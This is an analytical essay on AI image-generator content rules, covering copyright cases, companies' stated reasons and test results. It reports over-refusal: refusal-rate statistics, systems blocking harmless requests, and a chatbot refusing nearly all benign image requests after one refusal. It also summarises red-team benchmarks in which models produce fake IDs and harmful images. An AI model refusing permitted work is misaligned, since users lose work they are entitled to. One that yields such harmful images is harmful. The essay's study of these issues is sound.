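The Midjourney case could provide better evidence than the 2024 studies on how often people make pictures of protected characters. In a June 2026 ruling on which documents the parties must share, the court referred to "tens of millions" of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties were finalising a method for sampling them. The figure shows demand is large, but it isn't a count of infringing pictures, because some prompts may have failed and others may have produced parodies.

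The same ruling makes it harder to learn how well any safeguards worked. Midjourney wanted every prompt that the studios' lawyers had tried while preparing the case. The judge let the studios withhold the prompts they hadn't relied on, because these would reveal the lawyers' thinking. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, worries about the effect on fair use. If the difficulty of getting an infringing picture matters, then so does whether a picture of Darth Vader appeared on the first attempt or the two-hundredth, but the complaint shows only the successful attempts.

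She has a point, though the loss may be smaller than it looks. The judge noted that Midjourney could investigate the studios' prompts itself, and subscribers' prompts are better evidence of ordinary use than lawyers' prompts. Tushnet also suggests that a defendant could first present evidence of its safeguards, and the studios would then have to show that those safeguards didn't work.

In September, the court approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images and video, with captions, used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. This should help explain why the prompt "animated toys" produced characters from *Toy Story*. If the data includes thousands of stills from the film with generic captions, that would explain the result, and Midjourney could have prevented much of the problem by leaving them out.

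### Permission at Sora

OpenAI changed how its video app Sora handles copyrighted characters within a few weeks of launching Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025. At first, studios had to opt out if they didn't want their characters in users' videos. Videos of famous characters spread quickly, including one of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* reports that the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, complained about the spread of infringing videos, and that OpenAI then announced an opt-in policy. The company promised to block well-known characters on the app's public feed and to take down existing videos that didn't comply.

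An opt-in is much closer to ordinary copyright law, which generally requires permission before copying. It also makes the company that profits from the videos responsible for getting that permission. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, argued that rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material.

In December 2025, Disney agreed to license characters to OpenAI for three years and to take a $1 billion stake in the company. The license covered more than 200 characters, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown*. The plan included still pictures in ChatGPT as well as videos. But OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was ending Sora, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the companies were winding down the partnership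 too. They had never finalised the deal, and no money changed hands.

The deal is nonetheless good evidence that the rule was meant to protect copyright owners rather than to prevent offence or deception. OpenAI would have blocked a Mickey Mouse video in November but was to allow the same video a few months later, and the only difference would have been Disney's permission.

In the same week that Disney announced its deal with OpenAI, it sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing Google's AI services of infringing its copyrights on a massive scale. It sent another to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the Seedance video generator, in early 2026, amid an uproar in Hollywood over Seedance videos. The most notorious video showed Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, which raises questions about the likenesses of real people more than about characters.

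OpenAI's promise to block "well-known" characters suggests how the characters that copyright protects might differ from those that put a company at legal risk. Copyright protects the hero of an obscure webcomic as much as SpongeBob, provided the drawing is distinctive enough. But a filter can only recognise characters that someone has trained it to recognise, and companies have most reason to include the ones whose owners employ large legal departments. The webcomic artist has some protection because a model trained on very few images of her hero can't draw him from his name. But a user can get around that by uploading one of her strips and asking for a new episode, and she is unlikely to have an agreement with OpenAI or the money to sue it.

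## The reasons companies give for their rules

Companies tend to justify their rules by citing safety or creativity, and rarely say that they feared a lawsuit. These reasons call for some caution, since a company can find a respectable motive for almost any decision. They are still useful evidence of what a company is prepared to defend in public, even if they show less about why its staff chose a rule. Anyone can also check them against the rules, since a company that refuses images only to prevent harm shouldn't ban harmless ones.

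### Joanne Jang's case for fewer refusals

The most detailed explanation of a company's image rules is still *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, which Joanne Jang published the week of OpenAI's March 2025 launch. She gives several arguments for replacing blanket refusals with a narrower focus on real-world harm.

One reason is that, in Jang's view, employees of AI labs shouldn't decide what people may create, partly because they are bad at predicting what people will want. She writes that after every launch, the staff discovered uses they had never imagined, including some that seemed obvious in hindsight.

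Jang also argues that refusals do harm that nobody sees. The staff often caught themselves asking whether the world needed better tools for making memes when people could use the memes to hurt someone. She considers this a loaded question because it assumes that small everyday pleasures must be justified against a hypothetical worst case. She mentions the phrase "invisible graveyards", which critics of drug regulators use for patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval, though she finds it too morbid for her subject. The bias in image generation is similar. A harmful picture may end up in the news, while a user who gets a refusal usually just gives up, so a company that reacts to visible mistakes will refuse too much.

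She is probably right about that bias, but unseen benefits can justify almost any loosening of the rules, because nobody can count them. The benefits and costs also fall on different people. A user may enjoy a joke picture that humiliates a classmate, so the user's enjoyment doesn't settle whether the company should make it. Her argument is much stronger for pictures that contain no real person.

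Jang says that when staff considered "offensive" content, they asked whether their discomfort came from personal opinions or from potential real-world harm. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused requests to make someone's eyes look "moreAsian" or to make a person heavier, which implied that looking Asian or being heavy was offensive. But a teenager who wants to mock a classmate by making her look heavier would type the same words as someone with an innocent purpose, so the filter can't reliably apply Jang's distinction from the wording alone.

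She applies the same reasoning to hateful symbols. A complete ban on swastikas could "erase meaningful conversations", so OpenAI chose to allow some while it worked on better ways to detect harmful misuse. More generally, she attributes the permissive policies partly to "more precise technical levers". A company can therefore loosen a rule without changing its values. For example, a company that cares only about harm might sensibly block both a textbook and a recruitment flyer if its filter can't distinguish them, but should block only the flyer once it can.

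OpenAI "decided to play it safe" in decisions involving minors and chose stronger protections for them. Refusing a fifteen-year-old's harmless request also has downsides that are hard to see, but Jang doesn't weigh them here. This exception is easy to defend because the harms can be so severe, but it doesn't follow from her general argument.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, welcomed the change in a note on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. He writes that when OpenAI was the only lab with models worth using, it felt as if San Francisco's cultural values "were being pushed on the entire world". He thinks competition from labs in other countries has since ended this dominance. If he is right, that competition also slightly weakens Jang's argument about unseen losses, since a user OpenAI refuses can often get the picture elsewhere.

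Harm prevention predicts OpenAI's rule on hateful symbols, which allows them in a textbook but not on a flyer. It doesn't predict the ban on honest campaign posters, and the treatment of religious satire is especially hard to explain this way. In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI says it has moved from matching images against a list of categories to evaluating "real harmful-output risk", which is close to Jang's principle. Yet the same card lists religious satire among the categories that "should be protected against".

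OpenAI could reply that religious cartoons have led to killings, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The attackers there were people who objected to the cartoons, so refusing to make images for this reason gives the most violent objectors the most influence over what everyone else can draw.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec adds

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists three goals: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm". Outsiders usually have to infer that a company's rules are meant to protect the company, but OpenAI says so openly. It also makes a commercial argument for leniency. It lets developers who build on its models set many of their own restrictions, expecting that those who restrict their users too much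 will be "less competitive in an open market".

Most of OpenAI's Model Spec concerns chatbots, but its rule on erotica and gore explicitly covers visual content. The Model Spec ranks rules by who can change them. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. A "system" rule binds users and developers, but OpenAI can vary it, for example by product or by the user's age.

| Content | Level | Contexts in which the model may produce it |
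|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for serious harm | Root | None, even for teaching or history |
| Material on violent extremism | Root | Factual or critical discussion, never praise |
| Hateful material about protected groups | Root | Critical, analytical or educational use |
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | Science, history, news, art and similar uses |

These levels fit Jang's distinction between harm and discomfort quite well. Erotica and gore mostly make people uncomfortable, and OpenAI has kept the power to relax its rule against them. In a comment beside the rule, the company says it is exploring a "grown-up mode" that would allow both in age-appropriate settings, while still drawing "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, don't seem to have changed this. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention teenagers,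 false premises and small edits, but not erotica or gore.

Preventing harm to children could justify refusing erotica to adults if OpenAI couldn't tell the two apart. In October 2025 the company told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages and would treat anyone whose age remained uncertain as under 18. If that system works, this reason for refusing adults mostly disappears.

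The Model Spec also lets the model transform material that users supply, even if it would normally be off limits, because someone who already has the material gains little from a new version. The model must not add anything disallowed. Applied to photographs, this reasoning would support allowing the edits sought by Williams, the photographer of nudes who wanted Adobe's AI to change only his backgrounds, while still ruling out undressing a clothed person. OpenAI's examples mostly involve text, such as translating or correcting grammar, so the company may not intend the reasoning to cover pictures.

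OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants explicit rules. It says that training models to follow the company's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI still makes moral judgements, such as deciding that gore is acceptable in art but not for its own sake, and the essay acknowledges that being helpful and safe involves "inherently value-laden decision-making". OpenAI's claim that it should make these judgements in writing, where outsiders can criticise them, is more defensible. The essay also says that legal and communications staff contribute to the Model Spec, alongside researchers and safety staff.

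### Offence as a reason

While Jang asked her colleagues to look past their discomfort, Google tells users that Gemini should avoid outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offense". That aim explains its guideline against gratuitous violence, which applies even to fiction, but not why the same guidelines don't mention likenesses of real people. A fake picture of a man in handcuffs could easily harm and offend him.

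Google's usage policy allows for exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. Jang's argument also weighs benefits against harms, but Jang objects to requiring people to justify ordinary fun. Google's clause requires a justification for any use that breaks its rules, so a birthday meme that breaks one is unlikely to qualify.

As written, Google's exceptions clause covers even the ban on child sexual abuse material, where Google surely doesn't mean to use it. The clause therefore looks more like a way of keeping discretion than a principle that predicts particular decisions. When Google announced the clause in December 2024, it said the update introduced no new policies and didn't change enforcement. If that is accurate, its reviewers were already making such exceptions before Google published the reason for them.

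Midjourney explains its rules by describing the kind of place it wants to run, an "open-by-default community" whose content must be "Safe For Work". That term comes from office life and describes a setting, so Midjourney doesn't have to argue that nude images are morally wrong. The standard explains the ban on severed limbs very well, but it explains the ban on images for political campaigns less well. A plain landscape made for a campaign leaflet would break that rule, though nobody browsing the site would notice anything political about it.

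Midjourney could defend applying the same rules to private images by pointing out that users may later share them and that one set of rules costs less to enforce than two. It calls itself "a small team", so the cost of enforcement may matter a good deal. It also tells users that its decision-making "is not a democracy" and that it may punish violations of the "spirit" of its guidelines. A user who relies on the stated reason for a rule may therefore still be punished for a reason Midjourney has not stated.

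### Control, law and safety

SpaceXSI says it aims to "maximize your control" over its service while keeping use lawful, responsible and "safe for humanity". OpenAI opens its usage policy in almost the same way, promising safe and responsible use "while maximizing your control". This shared reason can't explain why the two companies have different rules on real people and campaign images, or why SpaceXSI has sold sexually explicit content that OpenAI tries to block.

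SpaceXSI's explanation fits some of its rules better than others. User control could explain why there is no general ban on sexual images of invented adults, and respect for law could explain the bans on defamation and false light. Neither explains the ban on using Grok's outputs to develop competing products. SpaceXSI puts that ban under the heading "Comply with the law", although the law doesn't generally stop customers from competing with their suppliers. Someone who trains a rival image generator on Grok's pictures harms SpaceXSI's business but doesn't obviously endanger anyone.

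Adobe's stated reasons also don't fully explain its rules. In its May 2026 guidelines, Adobe tells users not to break the law or harm others, and gives examples of what this forbids. Promoting terrorism is a sensible example, but explicit nudity is an odd one, because a nude of an invented adult is legal in most places and it's hard to say whom it harms. Adobe may well have good reasons for not wanting to make nudes that it doesn't give here.

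Adobe's older guidelines for its marketing products state two different goals, to maintain the quality of the content and to keep the products accessible in a "trustworthy way that fosters creativity and productivity". Trust is a good reason to ban infringing images, since a marketing department doesn't want to be sued over an advertisement, but creativity is a poor reason to ban all graphic violence, including in a poster for a horror film.

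### Restrictions as part of the brand

Some companies say their restrictions help distinguish them from competitors. *Our approach to generative AI with Adobe Firefly*, a post on Adobe's forum by an employee named Monahan, introduces a page about how the company develops its image models. Monahan hopes the page will "differentiate our approach from much of the broader industry" and guide the industry "to a more responsible place". These aims conflict slightly, because Adobe would no longer be different if everyone followed its example, though a company can sincerely believe in a practice that also helps it sell software.

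Microsoft has refused to build chatbots that produce erotica. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He added that other companies would build them, and warned that such bots could be "very dangerous". His refusal, unlike his warning, is about what kind of company Microsoft wants to be and doesn't depend on erotica harming anyone. It also fits Willison's picture of a market in which users can choose between companies with different values.

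Suleyman was talking about chatbots, and Microsoft's explanations for images are more conventional. In an article published by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, the company describes a white paper for American policymakers on the "urgent need to protect women and children from image-based sexual abuse". Its filters fit this aim well. Microsoft's *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* gives the example of a request for sexual content involving a child, which the system blocks before it generates an image. The aim doesn't justify refusing erotica about invented adults, so for that Microsoft has to rely on the danger Suleyman mentioned or on its own business preferences.

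Black Forest Labs is the German company behind the FLUX image models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) argues that high performance, open innovation and sensible safeguards "go hand in hand", and singles out non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material as risks. When the company partnered with the IWF, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, its chief executive, Robin Rombach, called preventing misuse "a fundamental part" of the company's mission.

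This focus on sexual abuse would explain a strict consent rule, and Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* has one. Users may not realistically show a real person in a sexual, degrading or misleading way without that person's "verified, documented, and informed consent". The focus doesn't explain why the policy also bans depicting minors in any "violent" manner. Read literally, that ban would rule out a storybook picture of Gretel pushing the witch into the oven.

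The claim that openness and safeguards go together also suits a company that gives models away. The claim has some basis, since training can make a downloaded model less likely to produce abusive images. But Black Forest Labs can't see whether a user at home has verified anyone's consent. Its *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025) begins its list of commitments with "creators and builders", who benefit most from open models and are also the company's customers.

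### Did the reasons come after the decisions?

OpenAI's rule on training other models is good evidence for the sceptical view that companies first decide what is profitable and then look for a principle that fits. The company's November 2026 policy bars customers from using its outputs, including images, to train models meant as substitutes for its own. The stated reason is that training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But the ban covers rival image generators that have excellent safeguards, and it doesn't cover unsafe models that don't compete with OpenAI's products. Its scope therefore matches the company's commercial interest much better than the stated reason.

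OpenAI also says that it revises its policies partly to ensure that they are "not overly restrictive". But all four changes in the summary of the same update clarify or add restrictions and protections, and none relaxes a rule.

Jang's post is open to suspicion too, since she was defending permissive rules in the week that OpenAI launched a product that benefited from them. But OpenAI had stated the principle before the launch, which partly answers the suspicion. TechSpot's *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated porn* reports that when OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024, Jang spoke to NPR about giving people "maximum control" and already ruled out deepfakes. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, dated 12 February 2025, promised freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions", about six weeks before the company relaxed its image rules. OpenAI's staff may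 still have known about the coming release when they wrote the principle.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that several rules stated arbitrarily in the first version followed from broader principles in the February version. The rules seem to have come before the reasons, but looking for reasons can also expose rules that have none. Mowshowitz notes that the February version also considerably loosened the rules on sexual content. Lawyers often work in a similar way, finding a principle behind earlier decisions and using it to overturn those that don't fit.

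A better reply to the sceptic would be a case in which a company followed its stated principle against its own interests. Altman's plan to allow erotica is a weak example, because erotica sells, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to allow it as well as a principled one. Altman did defend the plan through a wave of criticism as "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". But he also said that the reaction had blown up "much more than I thought it was going to", which suggests that he hadn't knowingly accepted that much criticism. In the end OpenAI didn't follow the principle either. According to The Next Web, the news that it had shelved the plan broke on 25 March 2026, the day that OpenAI published its essay on user freedom and the Model Spec.

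The decision on hateful symbols is more convincing. Few people choose an image generator because it can draw swastikas, and a single ugly example could have led to a week of bad headlines. Jang foresaw that critics would accuse OpenAI of "lowering its safety standards", and she defended the decision under her own name anyway. If OpenAI had cared only about its reputation, it would probably have kept a complete ban. It may also have wanted to avoid complaints from teachers and historians, but that benefit was small compared with the risk.

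## Tests of how the systems behave

OpenAI's own test results are a partial check on its promise of fewer refusals. Academics, journalists and campaign groups have also tested several companies' generators on the same prompts. Their methods vary in quality, but most of the results suggest that generators enforce a rule best when a filter can detect the violation in the image. Rules on nudity therefore work much better than rules on fraud.

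### The price of extra refusals

When OpenAI launched a new image generator in March 2025, it published two scores for its safety system. One is the share of test conversations in which the system did not make an image that broke the model policy. The other is the share in which it did not refuse a request that the policy allowed. OpenAI calculated both scores with only its filters running, and again with the chat model also able to refuse.

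On prompts from outside testers trying to defeat the safeguards, the chat model's refusals raised the safe-output score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for not over-refusing from 0.941 to 0.856. If the test contained 1,000 violating and 1,000 permitted requests, the refusals would have stopped 16 more violations and turned away 85 more permitted requests, or about 5.3 permitted requests for each violation stopped. OpenAI doesn't publish the actual mix. If there were ten permitted requests for every violating one, the refusals would have turned away about 53 permitted requests for each violation stopped.

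The same calculation for other sets of prompts gives these results:

| Test prompts | Extra violations stopped per 1,000 | Extra permitted requests refused per 1,000 | Refused per violation stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects, outside testers | 16 | 85 | 5.3 |
| All subjects, machine-generated | 6 | 69 | 11.5 |
| Erotic, outside testers | 8 | 28 | 3.5 |
| Erotic, machine-generated | 2 | 16 | 8.0 |
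| Violent, abusive or hateful, outside testers | 38 | 122 | 3.2 |
| Violent, abusive or hateful, machine-generated | 9 | 68 | 7.6 |
| Real-world scenarios | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

Refusals by the chat model had a worse trade-off on the machine-generated prompts because the filters alone had already stopped nearly all the violations. On the outside testers' prompts, the trade-off was about the same for erotic images as for violent or hateful ones. The erotic figure is uncertain, though, because it rests on a gain of 0.8 percentage points on 364 examples, or about three images.

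Whether 5.3 wrongful refusals per prevented violation is too many depends on how harmful the violation is. OpenAI's scores count a sexual deepfake of a classmate and a slightly too bloody battle scene as one violation each, though the deepfake can do lasting damage and the battle scene does hardly any. Preventing the deepfake is easily worth disappointing five other users, but even one wrongful refusal may be too many to prevent the battle scene.

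On the outside testers' prompts about violent, abusive or hateful subjects, the chat model's refusals also raised the share of permitted requests that the system refused, from about 8% to 20%. The system was therefore noticeably stricter near the boundary of what was allowed than the policy Jang defended.

On prompts based on real-world scenarios, OpenAI's full system refused only 0.7% of permitted requests, so most users would rarely have noticed these refusals. Surprisingly, it produced images that broke the policy more often on these prompts (about 7%) than on the testers' hostile ones (about 3%), and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

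OpenAI accepted a much higher error rate to protect children. In its test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier that detects children in uploaded photographs recognised 97% of the realistic children. But one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, and it correctly labelled only 78% of the realistic adults. These figures imply roughly 270 false alarms and about 33 missed children, which is consistent with the trade-off OpenAI said it wanted.

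### Blocked requests and harmless substitutes

OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't give an over-refusal score, so outsiders can't repeat this calculation for the newer models. Instead, OpenAI reports what happened to prompts that it designed to produce violating images. Each prompt ended in a block, a harmless picture or a violating picture that the user would have seen. These are the September 2026 results for Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models:

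| Subject | Blocked | Harmless picture | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 89.1% | 10.4% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 25.4% | 72.9% | 1.69% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 23.9% | 74.5% | 1.64% |
| Self-harm | 22.3% | 76.6% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 83.1% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 15.4% | 84.6% | 0.00% |
| Hate | 11.9% | 87.7% | 0.36% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 10.2% | 86.9% | 2.86% |
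| Political | 9.2% | 90.4% | 0.35% |

One explanation for the gap between sexual and hateful prompts is that OpenAI bans all erotic images but judges hateful ones by context. The system then has little to offer someone who asks for an erotic picture. With a hateful prompt, it can sometimes draw the requested subject without the hatred, for example if a swastika is acceptable in a history lesson.

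But the prompts may explain the gap. A request for a racist cartoon of a family can produce an ordinary picture of a family, which counts as harmless, while a request for explicit sex leaves less to draw once the sexual content is removed. The results also depend on how OpenAI trained the model. In the April 2026 tests of Images 2.0, the standard mode produced violating images from 22.0% of 3,112 hostile prompts before any blocking. The "thinking" mode did so for only 6.7%, which OpenAI says is because it had learned to turn such requests into safe ones. After blocking, about 99% of the results were safe in both modes.

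*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found a different pattern in older systems. GPT-5 avoided harmful results more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task, and most of GPT-5's harmless results were refusals. OpenAI may have since moved from refusing to substituting, but the two tests used different prompts.

In the 2025 over-refusal tests, which used outside testers' prompts, the full system wrongly refused about 12% of permitted requests on erotic subjects and 20% on violent, abusive or hateful ones. The category ban therefore caught a smaller share of innocent requests than the contextual rules did, although a ban sounds blunter. A filter can recognise nudity fairly easily, but deciding whether a picture praises extremists takes judgement, and a cautious filter refuses unclear cases. The category-ban explanation is plausible, but the September figures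 can't confirm it.

Some of those figures also come from very few prompts. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39, and a system that failed 5% of the time would get through 39 prompts without a failure about one time in seven. The wrongdoing result corresponds to about seven violating images in 245, and the sexual result to one in 193. OpenAI found no statistically significant change from Images 2.0 in the share of violating pictures shown. The September results predate Images 2.6.

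### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A better way to tell a blunt filter from a discerning one is to give it pairs of similar prompts, one harmless and one harmful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, did this for nine subjects. Their harmless prompts sound alarming, like one for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. A language model wrote the prompts, and people checked samples of them. The test used 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. In this selection from the results, the first figure in each cell is the share of harmless prompts refused and the second is the share of harmful ones:

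| Subject | Google's Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | DALL·E 3 for developers | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68% / 100% | 37% / 100% | 34% / 99% | 62% / 100% |
| Violence | 33% / 60% | 34% / 69% | 15% / 54% | 87% / 97% |
| Copyright | 10% / 15% | 47% / 72% | 6% / 35% | 3% / 12% |
| Private individuals | 36% / 59% | 88% / 93% | 8% / 55% | 15% / 10% |
| All nine subjects | 29% / 49% | 52% / 76% | 19% / 57% | 36% / 55% |

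The hosted systems refused almost every harmful sexual prompt but differed widely on copyright and private individuals. FLUX1.1 Pro is the clearest case of filtering by appearance. According to Cheng and colleagues, it relied on checking the finished image for sexual and violent content. It refused nearly nine in ten harmless prompts about violence, and it refused harmless prompts about private individuals slightly more often than harmful ones.

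DALL·E 3 refused 52% of the harmless prompts in ChatGPT, but only 19% in the version for developers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. A company's refusals may therefore depend on who it expects to use a product as well as on its principles.

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and subjects (1 would be perfect). But the developers' version of DALL·E 3 did better than Imagen 3 on both measures, giving safe responses to more of the harmful prompts (67% against 58%) and refusing fewer of the harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which used a language model to interpret the prompt.

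These refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Cheng and colleagues kept only the harmless prompts that another AI model often refused and ran FLUX at its strictest setting. Some of their "harmful" labels are also debatable. One prompt labeled harmful asks for men in a dim warehouse studying a map of heroin-smuggling routes, a scene that could appear in a crime drama. FLUX and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of critical flaws in the filters, but debatable labels may partly explain it.

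### Harmful images that look harmless

A forged certificate contains no blood or nudity, so a filter for shocking content will miss it. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators on requests for images like this, which look innocuous but would help someone carry out a harmful plan. GPT Image 2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, had the highest refusal rate, at only 5.38%. Google's four Nano Banana models refused between 2.54% and 2.99% of the requests.

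GPT Image 2 also made the most effective harmful images. By the benchmark's ratings, 94.62% of its images were highly effective at achieving the harmful aim, compared with 24.81% for the original Gemini Nano Banana. A weak model that refuses nothing may therefore be less dangerous in practice than a very capable one that refuses occasionally.

OpenAI's figures for the same model look far more reassuring. In its own test, Images 2.0 showed a violating picture for only 2.45% of the prompts about wrongdoing. The model blocked just 9.8% of those prompts, so the rate was low mainly because OpenAI judged nearly all the remaining pictures harmless. Both tests found few refusals, and they differ mainly on how dangerous the pictures were, which may be largely because they used different prompts. OpenAI also graded the pictures against its own policy, while *FVH-Bench* rated how useful they would be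 to a wrongdoer.

AI models seem to catch more harmful images when the rules they check against are more specific. In the benchmark, a model caught 62.6% of harmful images when it reviewed them against a general safety policy, and 90.8% when the policy was broken into separate conditions.

Requests for fake identity documents are a good test of whether the systems follow the published rules, because forging such documents is illegal almost everywhere and several of the policies expressly ban illegal uses. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* describes a June 2026 audit covering documents from 17 countries. None of the 16 models consistently refused. Five, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, made convincing documents for adults. The Gemini and Grok consumer apps also made documents for children, while ChatGPT's app declined. The audit came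 from a vendor that may benefit from alarm about fake documents.

A smaller test also found ChatGPT to be more cautious. For *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, Abrar gave four chatbots a template of a Bangladeshi identity card and asked them to change the photograph and personal details. Gemini and Grok complied with little resistance, but ChatGPT and Claude gave warnings. Abrar used a single task, so the result is weak evidence about other documents.

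Google's generator sometimes declines harmless requests more often than harmful ones. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, sent each model 5,493 requests for ordinary scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture 0.3% of the time. Google's Nano Banana 2 failed 21.2% of the time, mostly on prompts about race, religion and professions, though those subjects make up about two thirds of the prompts. Some of the failures may have been technical. Even so, no plausible principle would justify declining a fifth of such scenes while refusing only 3% of the requests in *FVH-Bench*.

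### Pictures of politicians

Image generators have followed the rules more closely in tests on politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported in March 2024 that four generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT, produced election disinformation in 41% of cases when tested with 40 prompts about the coming US presidential election. In a later test that year, with prompts about American and European leaders, Midjourney failed in 40% of cases and ChatGPT in about 3%, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

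OpenAI was still trying to block all images of public figures at the time, and ChatGPT's low failure rate suggests the block mostly worked. Gao and colleagues note that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images related to US political campaigns before election day. After OpenAI dropped the block, its new generator failed in 80% of cases in NewsGuard's 2026 midterm test. The two tests used different prompts, so their failure rates can't be compared precisely, but one would expect the rate to rise after the policy change.

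The Tow Center's protest test supports the same conclusion. Sora, which has an opt-in rule, was much more restrictive than ChatGPT, which has an opt-out rule. Grok, which CJR described as "anything goes", was the least restrictive of the three.

### Inconsistent refusals

Users often complain that the same system treats similar requests differently. Gao and colleagues searched Reddit for complaints about moderation in six AI tools. They took a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers coded each one. Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the context of creative work, and users of five complained that it was inconsistent and blocked harmless requests.

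In one example, DALL·E rejected a user's request for a portrait because it contained the word "headshot", presumably because the word can also mean a shooting. Another user asked for four pencil sketches of foxes, but the filter blocked one and ChatGPT couldn't explain why. The filter also blocked a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but allowed one of Nightwing and Starfire, less famous characters from the same publisher. Legal risk might explain this difference, though it could also be chance.

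Some users also described consequences that a refusal rate doesn't measure. One was so afraid of warnings that they stopped using DALL·E. Another waited five months to get a suspended account back. Jang worried about unseen losses like these.

Reddit posts can't show how common such problems are, because people who get the picture they wanted seldom write about it. Gao and colleagues also searched for words such as "censor" and "ban", which favours complaints, though they still found users who were glad that the systems blocked pornography and scams. Their sample dates from October 2024 and covers text as well as images.

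Controlled tests confirm that refusals can be erratic. *The Violation State* (2026) examined what happens after a chatbot refuses one image request on policy grounds. In 30 such chats, the chatbot then refused 116 of 120 harmless image requests, including every request for a coffee cup. In ten chats without an earlier refusal, it granted all 40 such requests. Requests for code succeeded either way, so the problem affected only images. An auditor who runs many prompts in one chat could therefore make a system look much stricter than it is.

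OpenAI still seems to moderate the same model differently in ChatGPT and in its API, the service for programmers. In *API Issue*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API kept blocking pictures as sexual, even on a low moderation setting, although ChatGPT would make them. This is one person's account, but Cheng and colleagues found the reverse with DALL·E 3, where ChatGPT was stricter. Results also depend on when a system is tested. On X, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% within weeks, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

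*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that three commercial generators blocked prompts about politics in countries such as China and Russia much more often than equivalent prompts about Western countries. It calls this "geopolitically skewed content moderation". The generators had several chances to answer each prompt, so random errors are unlikely to explain the difference. None of the six providers' usage policies treats Russian politics differently from French politics. The companies may have unpublished rules, or their filters may have learned to associate certain countries with trouble.

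### Models running without hosted filters

Some tests covered downloadable models, which ran without a company's filters. The open models that *UniSAFE* tested had no working safeguards. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an add-on checker refused only 3% of the harmful prompts.

The models produce some kinds of prohibited images more readily than others. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested five of them with prompts on several harmful subjects and used automated moderation tools to flag the results. On sexual prompts, the tools flagged only about 10% of the images from the three models released by AI companies, compared with 33% and 46% for two variants tuned by users. On self-harm prompts, however, one tool flagged 73% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images as violent.

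Developers would get this result if they removed explicit pictures from the training data but left violent ones in. If that is what happened, the stricter treatment of nudity is built into the models themselves as well as the filters around them. The two variants suggest that users can undo it with further training. AbsoluteReality, the variant that produced the most sexual images, was also the least likely to produce gore.

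## How rules changed after scandals, complaints and new laws

The drop in revealing Grok images on X in early 2026 followed a worldwide scandal and several hurried restrictions. Other providers have also changed their rules or filters in recent years, usually after a public complaint:

| Case | Rule before | What happened | Rule after | Principle that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2026 | No pornographic likenesses | Users publicly undressed women and children | No nudification or sexual edits of real people | Depicted person, with legal exposure explaining the timing |
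| Sora and the dead, 2025 | Historical figures allowed | Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate complained | Estates can object | Depicted person, extended to the family |
| Sora and performers, 2025 | Living people must opt in | An actor appeared without agreeing | Same rule, stronger safeguards | Depicted person |
| Stability AI, 2025 | No general ban on sexual acts | No obvious scandal | Sexual acts barred | Legal and commercial exposure, tentatively |
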